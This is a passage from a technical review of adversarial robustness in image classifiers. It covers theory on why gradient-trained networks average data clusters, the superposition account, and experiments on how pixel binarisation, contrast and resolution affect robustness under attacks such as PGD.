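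Two centres of opposite classes are √(2d) apart, so half the distance between them is √(d/2). A classifier that picks the nearest centre would withstand any perturbation smaller than this half-distance, regardless of k. With ten clusters, the linear classifier's minimal perturbation is only 45% of the half-distance.

The perturbation is small because the attacker spreads it over all k clusters. It subtracts a little of each positive centre and adds a little of each negative one. Each of these k changes lowers the score by d/k, so together they cancel the whole score of d. But the changes are at right angles to each other, so their combined length is only √k times the length of one.

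The adversarial example also hardly resembles any particular cluster of the other class, because it moves only a fraction t = 1/k of the way to any one opposing centre.

| Clusters in total, k | Minimal perturbation | As a share of the half-distance | t towards one opposing centre | Angle between the perturbation and the line to that centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71√d | 100% | 0.5 | 0° |
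| 10 | 0.32√d | 45% | 0.1 | 63° |
| 50 | 0.14√d | 20% | 0.02 | 78° |
| 200 | 0.07√d | 10% | 0.005 | 84° |

These numbers fit the formulas for a tilted boundary, with a cosine of √(2/k). Adding clusters has the same effect as tilting the boundary further, so resemblance falls faster than size. If we represent the target class by its mean instead of one cluster centre, t is 2/(k + 2), which is 0.17 instead of 0.1 for ten clusters.

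### Why gradient descent averages the clusters

Li and colleagues prove that a small neural network trained by gradient descent ends up close to this kind of classifier. Their data have k orthogonal cluster centres of length √d, divided roughly equally between two classes. They generate each image by picking a cluster uniformly at random and adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to every value of its centre. The training labels give each image's class but not its cluster.

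The network has one hidden layer of 2m neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Half of the neurons count towards the positive class and half towards the negative class:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}(w^+_r\cdot x + b^+_r) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}(w^-_r\cdot x + b^-_r).$$

The output weights of ±1/m stay fixed, and training adjusts only the w's and b's, starting from very small random values. Li and colleagues prove that after enough steps, with high probability, every positive neuron has

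$$w^+_r \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{j \in \text{class } +}\mu_j,$$

and every negative neuron has the same form with the negative centres. The factor λ is the same for all neurons. Each neuron has therefore learned the average of its class's clusters, and no neuron specialises in one cluster.

The proof follows the weights through training. At the start they are close to zero, so the network's score is about the same for every image, and every image affects the weights about equally. After a single step, every positive neuron responds to every positive training image. From then on, images from all the clusters of the class affect the same neurons. If the network begins to score one cluster higher than the others, the loss on that cluster's images shrinks and they affect the weights less, so the other clusters catch up and the cluster components stay nearly equal throughout training.

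The averaged network labels almost all new images correctly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero for L2 perturbations of order √(d/k). A network of the same type can be much more robust if it has one neuron per cluster, each computing ReLU(μ_j·x − d/2). Subtracting d/2 makes a neuron output zero unless the image is fairly close to its cluster, so an attacker can't combine small contributions from many clusters. Li and colleagues prove that this network is robust to perturbations of up to √d/3. No classifier can do better than order √d, because the cluster centres are only √(2d) apart.

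The theorem describes what happens as k and d become large and gives little information about small numbers of clusters. For balanced classes, the attack in the proof has length 4√(d/k), which is shorter than the half-distance only if there are more than 32 clusters. The proof also requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰. Li and colleagues chose such conditions to make the calculation tractable, and say that tighter ones may be possible.

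### Labelling the clusters separately

If averaging causes the weakness, a network that has to tell the clusters apart should be more robust. Li and colleagues prove this for the same data. They label each training image by cluster and train a network with k outputs, each fed by its own small group of neurons. To recover the original two classes, they add up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones.

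Gradient descent now aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier is almost perfectly accurate on clean images and under any perturbation of size up to √d/10. The proven advantage again appears only when the number of clusters, k, is large. With balanced classes, k must exceed 1,600 for 4√(d/k) to be smaller than √d/10.

Cluster labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that identifies every cluster almost perfectly, with a training loss near zero, but is vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k). Its neuron for cluster j points along μ_j plus the sum of all the centres in the same class. The extra term doesn't change which cluster scores highest, but it lets an attacker shift the scores of all the clusters in a class together. The improvement therefore depends on gradient descent finding the network with separate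 features.

### Experiments on synthetic and real images

Li and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data with ten clusters, five per class, in 3,072 dimensions. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons on 1,000 examples for 100 steps and measured the cosine between each neuron's weights and each cluster centre. With two labels, every neuron was about equally aligned with all five clusters of its own class, whereas with ten labels each neuron was aligned with one cluster.

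They then varied the conditions one at a time:

| What they varied | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 to 50,000 | Averaging persists |
| Cluster centre strength relative to noise | 0.5 to 2 | Averaging persists |
| Cosine between centres | 0.00001 to 0.009 | Averaging persists |
| Shortest and longest centre | 1.0 and 1.0, to 0.6 and 1.4 | Averaging persists |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Averaging needs a small rate |
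| Size of the initial weights | 0.00001 to 0.001 | Averaging needs small weights |

More data doesn't solve the problem, which is consistent with the theory. But a cosine of 0.009 still corresponds to nearly a right angle, so this test provides little evidence about clusters that look alike. The last two rows are relevant in practice because many real networks start from larger weights.

In experiments with real images, Li and colleagues merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer) into one class and the other five into another. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only the last layers. The mean feature vector of each original class was its cluster centre. The neurons again averaged the five clusters in each merged class when there were two labels, and separated them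 when there were ten. The result was the same with image features from CLIP. In both cases the clusters were in a network's feature space, where images of one class already lay close together.

Li and colleagues also measured robustness in deep networks trained from scratch. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and to separate the two classes of the five-against-five split on CIFAR-10. One network was trained with two labels and the other with ten. To score both on the two-class task, they summed the ten-label network's outputs for the labels in one merged class and subtracted those for the other. This makes the comparison fairer because the ten-label network isn't penalised for confusing labels within a merged class, such as airplane and bird. Under PGD, the ten-label network had higher robust accuracy on both datasets as the perturbations grew, in both L2 and L∞.

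The robustness result fits the theory but doesn't establish the mechanism. Li and colleagues demonstrated averaging in small networks on top of pretrained features, but measured robustness in pixel space on different networks. Ten labels also carry more information than two, and a deep network may learn better features from them for reasons other than averaging. Experiments that merge or relabel classes in more controlled ways can test this further.

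### Proofs for wider networks

An earlier theorem, from *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023), reaches a similar conclusion without tracking each step of training. It concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many different weights can fit the same training data, and implicit bias is a training method's tendency to reach some of them rather than others. Once gradient flow has made the training loss small enough, the direction of the weights is known to converge to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every training image with a fixed margin.

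Frei and colleagues prove that on clustered data, every such stationary point of a two-layer ReLU network is accurate on new images and vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k), if each class has a fixed share of the clusters. The result holds for any number of neurons and doesn't depend directly on the initial weights. It covers networks with both layers trained and allows the cluster centres to be slightly correlated. Its main restriction compared with the theorem of Li and colleagues is that it describes the limit of training, which gradient descent may approach very slowly.

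The theory's adversarial perturbation is a multiple of the vector w in the linear illustration. Adding it fools the network on nearly all images of one class, and subtracting it does the same for the other class. The same perturbation works on every network that gradient flow could converge to. The theory therefore offers an explanation of universal perturbations and of why perturbations often transfer between networks.

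The same data are easy to classify robustly by copying the label of the nearest training image. If the noise is weak enough, images from the same cluster are a distance of order 1 apart, while images from different clusters are of order √d apart, so fooling this classifier takes a perturbation of order √d. The network's vulnerability therefore comes from its training, not from a lack of space between the classes.

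The formal conditions are strict, however. The inequality that Frei and colleagues assume can't hold at all in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, at the noise level that Li and colleagues used. If the noise is reduced to 1/√d per pixel value and the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal, the inequality can hold for up to nine clusters. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more.

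### Changing the activation function

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) compares two explicit classifiers on k orthogonal clusters whose centres are scaled to length 1. One uses the average of each class, and the other uses every cluster centre separately. When the noise is small, the averaging classifier withstands perturbations slightly below 1/√k but fails slightly above that. The other classifier's threshold is √2/2, which is half the distance between two centres. Both thresholds are the same as in the linear illustration. With ten clusters, they are 0.32 and 0.71.

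Min and Vidal conjectured that a ReLU network trained from small initial weights converges to the averaging classifier. Li and colleagues proved this in their setting, with the output weights fixed.

They also propose a way to make training find the separate clusters without giving it any extra labels. They replace the ReLU with

$$\frac{[\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)]^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron that averages five orthogonal clusters has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. With p = 3, its response to each is therefore multiplied by 0.2, while a neuron aligned with one cluster keeps its full response to that cluster. During training, the clusters a neuron already points towards pull it hardest, so it tends to specialise.

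Min and Vidal proved part of this for a training set that consists of the exact cluster centres. When p = 1, a neuron close to the class average stays close to it. When p is at least 3, a neuron that starts away from the average never gets close. In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 hidden neurons, the trained networks matched the averaging classifier for p = 1 and the separate-cluster classifier for p = 3, and the p = 3 network was much more robust.

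Min and Vidal's results on images are harder to interpret. When networks classified MNIST digits as odd or even, robust accuracy under an L∞ attack rose with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. But the neurons did not learn individual digits. The new activation function also made networks more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the labels already separate the digits, so separating merged clusters cannot explain all of that gain. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden features vary in more directions when p is larger.

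Another test used the Caltech256 photographs, whose 256 categories were sorted into ten groups of unrelated categories. The classifier took features from a pretrained network as input. Higher values of p again improved accuracy and robustness.

### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

#### Orthogonal centres

The argument doesn't depend on the clusters being orthogonal, which real clusters rarely are. Suppose that every pair of centres in the linear illustration has the same cosine ρ, for example because all the images share a bright background. The minimal perturbation and the half-distance then both shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so their ratio stays at √(2/k).

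The ratio does change if clusters of the same class are more alike than clusters of different classes. If the cosine is ρ within a class and 0 between classes, the ratio becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k} + \Big(1-\frac{2}{k}\Big)\rho}.$$

With ten clusters and ρ = 0.5, the minimal perturbation is 77% of the half-distance, compared with 45% for unrelated clusters. At this ρ, it never falls below 71%, however many clusters there are. The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of multimodality on its own. Averaging should shrink the perturbation much less for a class of ten dog breeds than for a class that combines dogs, ships and teapots. The five-against-five split of CIFAR-10 is close to the worst case, because it groups cats with airplanes and dogs with ships.

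#### Equal cluster sizes

All three theoretical papers give every cluster the same probability. If training gave a rare cluster less weight, its images would be easier to attack. In the linear illustration with ten clusters, if one centre enters w with a tenth of the weight of the others, the minimal perturbation from that centre is 0.033√d, compared with 0.33√d from the rest. The loss function counteracts this imbalance because images with low scores produce larger gradients, so the effect should be strongest early in training. Averaging perturbation sizes over the whole dataset could hide it.

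#### Shallow networks

The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer. A deep network could separate the clusters in its early layers and average them only at the end, as in the experiments with pretrained features. The minimal perturbation in pixel space would then also depend on how strongly the early layers amplify small changes, so a result of √(d/k) in feature space doesn't predict a particular size in pixels.

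#### No adversarial training

Ordinary training produces the averaging, and adversarial training partly undoes it. Li and colleagues trained a wider network on their synthetic data against L2 perturbations and found the best robustness with a training radius of 40, close to the half-distance of 39.2 for 3,072 dimensions. The neurons became more specialised, though less so than with cluster labels. Robustness improved greatly but stayed slightly lower than with cluster labels. The theory therefore predicts that the number of clusters matters less when datasets are compared using adversarially trained networks.

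### The rival account of interference between features

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) attributes adversarial perturbations to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles, so changing one partly changes others. An attacker can combine these side effects to change the predicted label.

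They tested this with a task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network had to compress the evidence for k classes into m numbers and recover the label from them. With six classes in two dimensions, the perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the direction predicted from the overlaps between class features. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was 0.92. When m equalled k, the network kept the classes orthogonal, and 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the network's label without also changing the correct one.

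Robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2 fell as the packing became tighter:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving right along a row also adds classes, so an untargeted attack has more wrong labels to choose from. The comparison with the orthogonal case is therefore better evidence for interference than the steepness of the decline is.

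Stevinson and colleagues then put a bottleneck of m dimensions before the last layer of image classifiers. For each attack, they predicted from the overlaps between class features how the perturbation would affect classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with its actual effect. The CIFAR-10 results, at an L∞ budget of 2/255, were:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
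|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Interference affected the form of the attacks. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". But giving the ten classes ten dimensions barely improved robust accuracy, so packing in this layer can't be the main reason these classifiers were vulnerable. Features might still interfere in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but don't argue that it is necessary.

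The two accounts overlap, since an averaging network also represents many clusters with few directions. Both predict perturbations that spread over many features and so resemble the target class only slightly. In the interference account, the network uses few directions because it lacks room for more, while in the averaging account it has plenty of room but training fails to use it.

For a dataset with two classes and many clusters, adding dimensions should make the network more robust if it lacks room, but should do little if it averages the clusters. On orthogonal clusters the evidence favours averaging, because Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for any number of neurons, and Min and Vidal's ReLU network averaged ten clusters despite having 2,000 neurons.

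Averaging and interference also predict different effects of cluster labels when the network is narrow. Under averaging, separate labels should help because they force the network to tell the clusters apart, but under interference they could hurt because the network has to fit more class directions into the same space. The ten-label networks of Li and colleagues don't settle this, since they had far more than ten dimensions. Testing it would require comparing two labels with k labels in networks with bottlenecks narrower and wider than k.

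## Experiments that change the images

Researchers can test how an image property affects robustness by altering that property in a dataset's images and keeping the labels. They train one classifier on the original images and another on the altered ones, attack both, and compare their robustness. The task stays the same, so a difference in robustness must come from the alteration itself or from its effect on how well training and the attack work.

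### Making pixels more or less binary

MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, while CIFAR-10 pixels cover the whole range of brightness. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested whether this helps to explain why MNIST networks are so much more robust. They made MNIST less binary by blurring each digit and then keeping the brighter of the blurred and original values at every pixel, which gives the strokes soft grey edges. They also made a fully binary version by rounding. For CIFAR-10 they used a "saturation" formula that pushes each pixel value x towards black or white:

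$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}.$$

At level p = 2 nothing changes. At higher levels the mid-tones move towards black or white, so a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. The objects remain easy to recognise.

Ding and colleagues trained two networks on each variant, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They attacked the adversarially trained networks using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

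| Variant | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binary | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, blur width 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, blur width 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
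| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, black or white only | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Up to level 16, ordinary accuracy changes by about two percentage points, while robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 36. That rise is larger than the spread among the ten published CIFAR-10 defences that *Auto-ART* (2026) examines, whose robust accuracies range from 43% to 71% at the same budget. However, the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unattacked images drops from 85.4% to 79.9%.

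The result for binary MNIST doesn't depend on the strength of PGD. Ding and colleagues also trained networks with a method that gives a provable upper bound on the error rate under any attack within the budget. The bound was 3.0% on binary MNIST and 37.7% on the original MNIST.

Going from the original CIFAR-10 images to level 16 raised robust accuracy from 35.0% to 65.0% for the narrowest network and from 43.2% to 79.4% for the widest, so network size doesn't explain the result either.

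A theoretical example in the same paper shows that robustness can change even when no information is lost. In the example, every pixel value is uniformly random and the label depends on whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can flip the label of only about 6% of images. A reversible transformation of the images then makes the label depend on their average brightness. A perfect classifier still exists, but with 3,072 pixel values per image, an attacker with the same budget can flip at least 91% of the images by shifting every pixel slightly in the same direction.

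### Why saturation helps

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that saturation leaves the attacker less room to change the image, because a black pixel can only get brighter and a white one only darker. They repeated the attack without limiting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy stayed at 79.4% on CIFAR-10 at level 16 and fell only from 98.1% to 96.1% on binary MNIST, so they rejected this explanation.

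The second possible explanation is that saturation moves the classes further apart. Across the variants, robust accuracy tended to rise with the L2 distance between images of different classes. To test whether distance alone explained this, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and binary MNIST images until their class distances matched those of the blurred images. At a distance of 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for original digits and 98.6% for binary ones. Class distance therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers leave the question open.

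Another factor may be that, at level 16, a network could remove the perturbation completely by rounding each pixel to black or white. CIFAR-10 stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so every value is at least half a step from mid-grey. At level 16, the formula moves even the values closest to mid-grey to 0.25 and 0.75, so a perturbation of 8/255, or 0.031, can't push any pixel across the middle. Rounding would therefore produce the same images as in the last row of the table, on which an ordinary network is 80.3% accurate. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at level 16 was nearly the same, at 79.4%.

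Rounding would also explain the loss of clean accuracy, because it discards the shades that let the ordinary network reach 92.9%. It is also consistent with the test that matched class distances. The low-contrast binary digits had pixel values of about 0.1 and 0.9, so a perturbation of 0.3 could not push them past 0.5, whereas the blurred digits had many grey pixels near 0.5. Nobody has shown that the networks learned to round, but the calculation shows that robustness can depend on the gaps between individual pixel values as well as on the distance between whole images.

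Changing the images in a dataset can make them harder to classify but easier to classify robustly. Ding and colleagues replaced the Fashion-MNIST pictures with outlines found by an edge detector. Ordinary accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, since outlines contain less information, but robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

### Contrast

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, changed contrast more directly. They halved and doubled it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and trained a new network for each version. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. The L∞ budgets were 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

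Higher contrast usually meant higher robust accuracy. On MNIST without a defence, the half-contrast network's robust accuracy was 7 to 8 percentage points lower than the others' at 2/255, and 33 points lower under FGSM at 16/255. Without an attack, accuracy was 98.0% at half contrast and 98.3% at the original contrast, so the half-contrast digits were almost as easy to classify.

Much of this effect comes from using a fixed budget, because halving the contrast also halves the minimal perturbations of a network that adapts fully. Pan and Zufelt used the same budgets at every contrast, so their results don't show whether low-contrast images are less robust relative to their own contrast.

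Doubling the contrast helped less on MNIST, by 2 to 4 points, probably because most of its pixels were already close to black or white. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks sometimes scored lower with the double-contrast images than with the originals at 16/255. Pan and Zufelt suggest that too much contrast destroys useful features. Their undefended ImageNet networks scored below 5% under attack at every contrast level, too low to compare the levels.

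Camera settings may also affect robustness. Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images with gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a fixed power. Clean accuracy after ordinary training hardly changed, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied considerably.

### Enlarging images by copying pixels

Resolution is harder to isolate, because a larger photograph usually contains more detail. Replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels avoids this problem, since it adds pixels but no information. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did this to MNIST and proved that the limits on robustness grow in proportion to image width. A perturbation of L2 size ε is enough to fool every possible classifier on a given share of the small images if and only if one of size bε is enough on the same share of the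 large ones.

When an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a b × b block, a classifier can average each block to recover the small image. Averaging shrinks a perturbation's L2 norm by a factor of at least b, so a small-image classifier that withstands perturbations of norm ε becomes a large-image classifier that withstands perturbations of norm bε. The RMS change per pixel value stays the same, so copying pixels doesn't change how vulnerable the best possible classifier is.

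When the digits were enlarged from 28 to 112 pixels across, the L2 perturbations needed to fool adversarially trained networks roughly doubled with each doubling of the width, as the theorem predicts. Networks with ordinary training became far easier to fool as the digits grew, even when perturbations were measured in raw L2.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, whose images they enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Their networks had the same number of parameters at every size and very similar structures. Clean accuracy didn't change, but vulnerability at a fixed L∞ budget grew with the square root of the number of pixel values. Stronger adversarial training gradually removed the growth.

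They trace it to the classifiers' initial weights, not to the images. A neuron with d inputs normally starts with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps its output from growing with d. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by about d × ε/√d, or ε√d. They prove that this scaling holds for many standard networks before training, and their experiments show that ordinary training doesn't undo it.

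### Shrinking detailed photographs

Real photographs lose detail when they are shrunk, and the loss can outweigh any benefit from having fewer pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, 256 pixels across, and compared them with smaller copies. Adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the smaller ones.

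Pan and Zufelt resized images and found that smaller ones were generally harder to attack when the network had no defence, but this depended on the dataset. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, images of 14 by 14 pixels were the most robust, with one exception. On CIFAR-100, the original 32-pixel images were more robust than the 16-pixel and 64-pixel versions. Pan and Zufelt suggest that the 16-pixel images had lost too much detail for the network to separate 100 similar classes, while the 64-pixel images gave the attacker more pixels to change. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was between 0% and 3.1%, and they drew no conclusion.

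Compressing the images before classifying them often reversed the order. The defences were JPEG compression and total variance minimisation (TVM), which drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. At small budgets, larger images were usually more robust with these defences, because compression removed the perturbation and left enough detail to recognise the object. On 14-pixel digits, TVM did more harm than the attack at budgets up to 8/255. At 16/255, the smallest images were often the most robust again.

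This reversal is probably due more to the attacks than to the images. Pan and Zufelt don't describe any attack that took the compression into account. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke both defences with attacks that did. They ran the image through the compression as usual but treated it as having no effect when computing the gradient. If the compression involved random choices, they averaged over them. Their attack reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the strongest defence of this kind to 0%, at an RMS perturbation of 0.05.

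The problem is clearest with DeepFool. With either defence, accuracy under this attack was nearly the same at every budget and often close to normal. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie just across the decision boundary and a slight blur can push them back. High accuracy here therefore doesn't mean the defended classifier's minimal perturbation is large.

### Seed, food and synthetic images at four resolutions

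In the largest study of resolution, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across. The images came from three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

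At each resolution, they trained four types of network in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with denoising of the input. This made 192 networks. They attacked each network using PGD, with a budget too large to limit the perturbation, and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. For each network, they report the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

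On VegSeed, this figure for the most robust network fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400, a 15-fold drop. It also fell on the other two datasets, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that higher resolution makes adversarial examples easier to construct.

That conclusion depends on measuring perturbations per pixel value. The RMS change, which is the square root of the MSE, fell 3.9-fold, from 0.0258 to 0.0066, so by this measure the larger photographs were easier to attack. The total L2 norm is the RMS change multiplied by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values and a 400×400 one has 480,000, so √N rises from 111 to 693. The L2 norm therefore rose 1.6-fold, from 2.86 to 4.55, which means the larger photographs were harder to attack when the perturbation is measured over the whole image.

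The VegSeed comparison also mixes two network types, since the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other resolutions. Using ResNet-50 throughout gives a smaller drop in RMS and a larger rise in L2:

| Dataset and network | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | RMS change | Total L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust at each size | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | Falls 3.9-fold | Rises 1.6-fold |
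| VegSeed, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | Falls 2.4-fold | Rises 2.6-fold |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | Falls 2.4-fold | Rises 2.6-fold |
| ResynthDB, most robust at each size | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | Falls 4.7-fold | Rises 1.3-fold |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 5.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁷ | Falls 15-fold | Falls 2.5-fold |

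For the best possible classifier, enlarging images from 64 to 400 pixels by copying pixels leaves the RMS change constant and raises the L2 norm 6.25-fold. If vulnerability instead grows with the square root of the number of values, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for ordinary training, the L2 norm stays constant and the RMS change falls 6.25-fold. The ResNet-50 results on VegSeed and Food-30 are about halfway between these two cases. So these networks did not make full use of the larger images, and they became more fragile as measured by RMS change but less fragile as measured by L2 norm.

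On ResynthDB, the L2 norm of the perturbation fell clearly as resolution increased for seven of the 16 combinations of network and training, all with MobileNets or ResNet-50s. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues think resolution may have a stronger effect when a task relies on weak cues. The traces that identify an image generator are probably fine patterns, and at high resolution a network may learn to rely on patterns that a very small perturbation can imitate.

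### An assumption that the images violate

Theorems based on concentration of measure predict that high-dimensional data will be vulnerable, but they assume that each class is spread widely over the space of possible images. In the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, the spread enters through U, the highest probability density anywhere in the class. U is 1 if the class fills the whole space evenly, and larger if it is confined to a small part. With a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the share of images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within L2 distance ε is at least

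$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If U grows exponentially with the number of pixel values n, the bound can drop below zero and guarantee nothing.

To check this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class, with sides along the main directions in which the images vary. They write the volume as e^(−λn). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume falls at least exponentially with n, so U grows at least exponentially. At 32 pixels, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for an MSE above roughly λ/π, or 0.25. That is an RMS change of half the brightness range, whereas in the untargeted attacks an MSE below 10⁻³ was enough to fool even the most robust networks on 90% of images.

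The exact volumes are uncertain. The calculation needs more images than each image has pixel values, so at least 30,000 images per class were generated by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, and altered copies of them probably cover less space than new photographs would. But the estimates miss the theorem's requirement by such a wide margin that correcting for this is unlikely to satisfy it.

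A class confined to a small volume isn't necessarily easy to classify robustly. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that such confinement is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but the classes must also be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this second condition impractical to test on real images. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend they observed.

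### Targeted attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the concentration argument to targeted attacks. Suppose the classifier assigns at least a share V₀ of all possible images to the target class, however many pixels the images have. Expanding that region by slightly more than

$$\epsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

makes it cover at least half of the space. Expanding it by a further ε leaves out at most a share e^(−πε²), the same limit as for an untargeted attack. The extra cost of choosing the label is therefore at most about ε₀ in L2, which is 1.48 for a class with a thousandth of the space. This cost doesn't grow with the number of pixels. If the RMS size of the untargeted perturbation is constant, its L2 norm grows with √n and the extra cost becomes negligible by comparison.

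The theorem assumes that U is bounded. The images violate this assumption, so the theorem can't explain the experimental results. Its prediction also requires the L2 norm of untargeted perturbations to keep growing with resolution. If that norm stayed at 3, an extra 1.48 would add about 50% to it at any resolution.

In the experiments, the ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE mostly fell as the images got larger:

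| Dataset | Target | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

These are ratios of squared sizes. A targeted perturbation on VegSeed was about 1.95 times as long as an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 1.5 times as long at 400. Food-30 is the cleanest evidence of a decline, because the same type of network was the most robust at all four resolutions. On ResynthDB the ratio ended higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise in very small perturbations, but the most robust network also changed from a MobileNet to an EfficientNet and then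 to a CLIP model.

The choice of target affected perturbation size at every resolution. On Food-30 at 400 pixels, the hardest target needed an MSE 1.7 times the average for all targets.

### Network fit and attack strength

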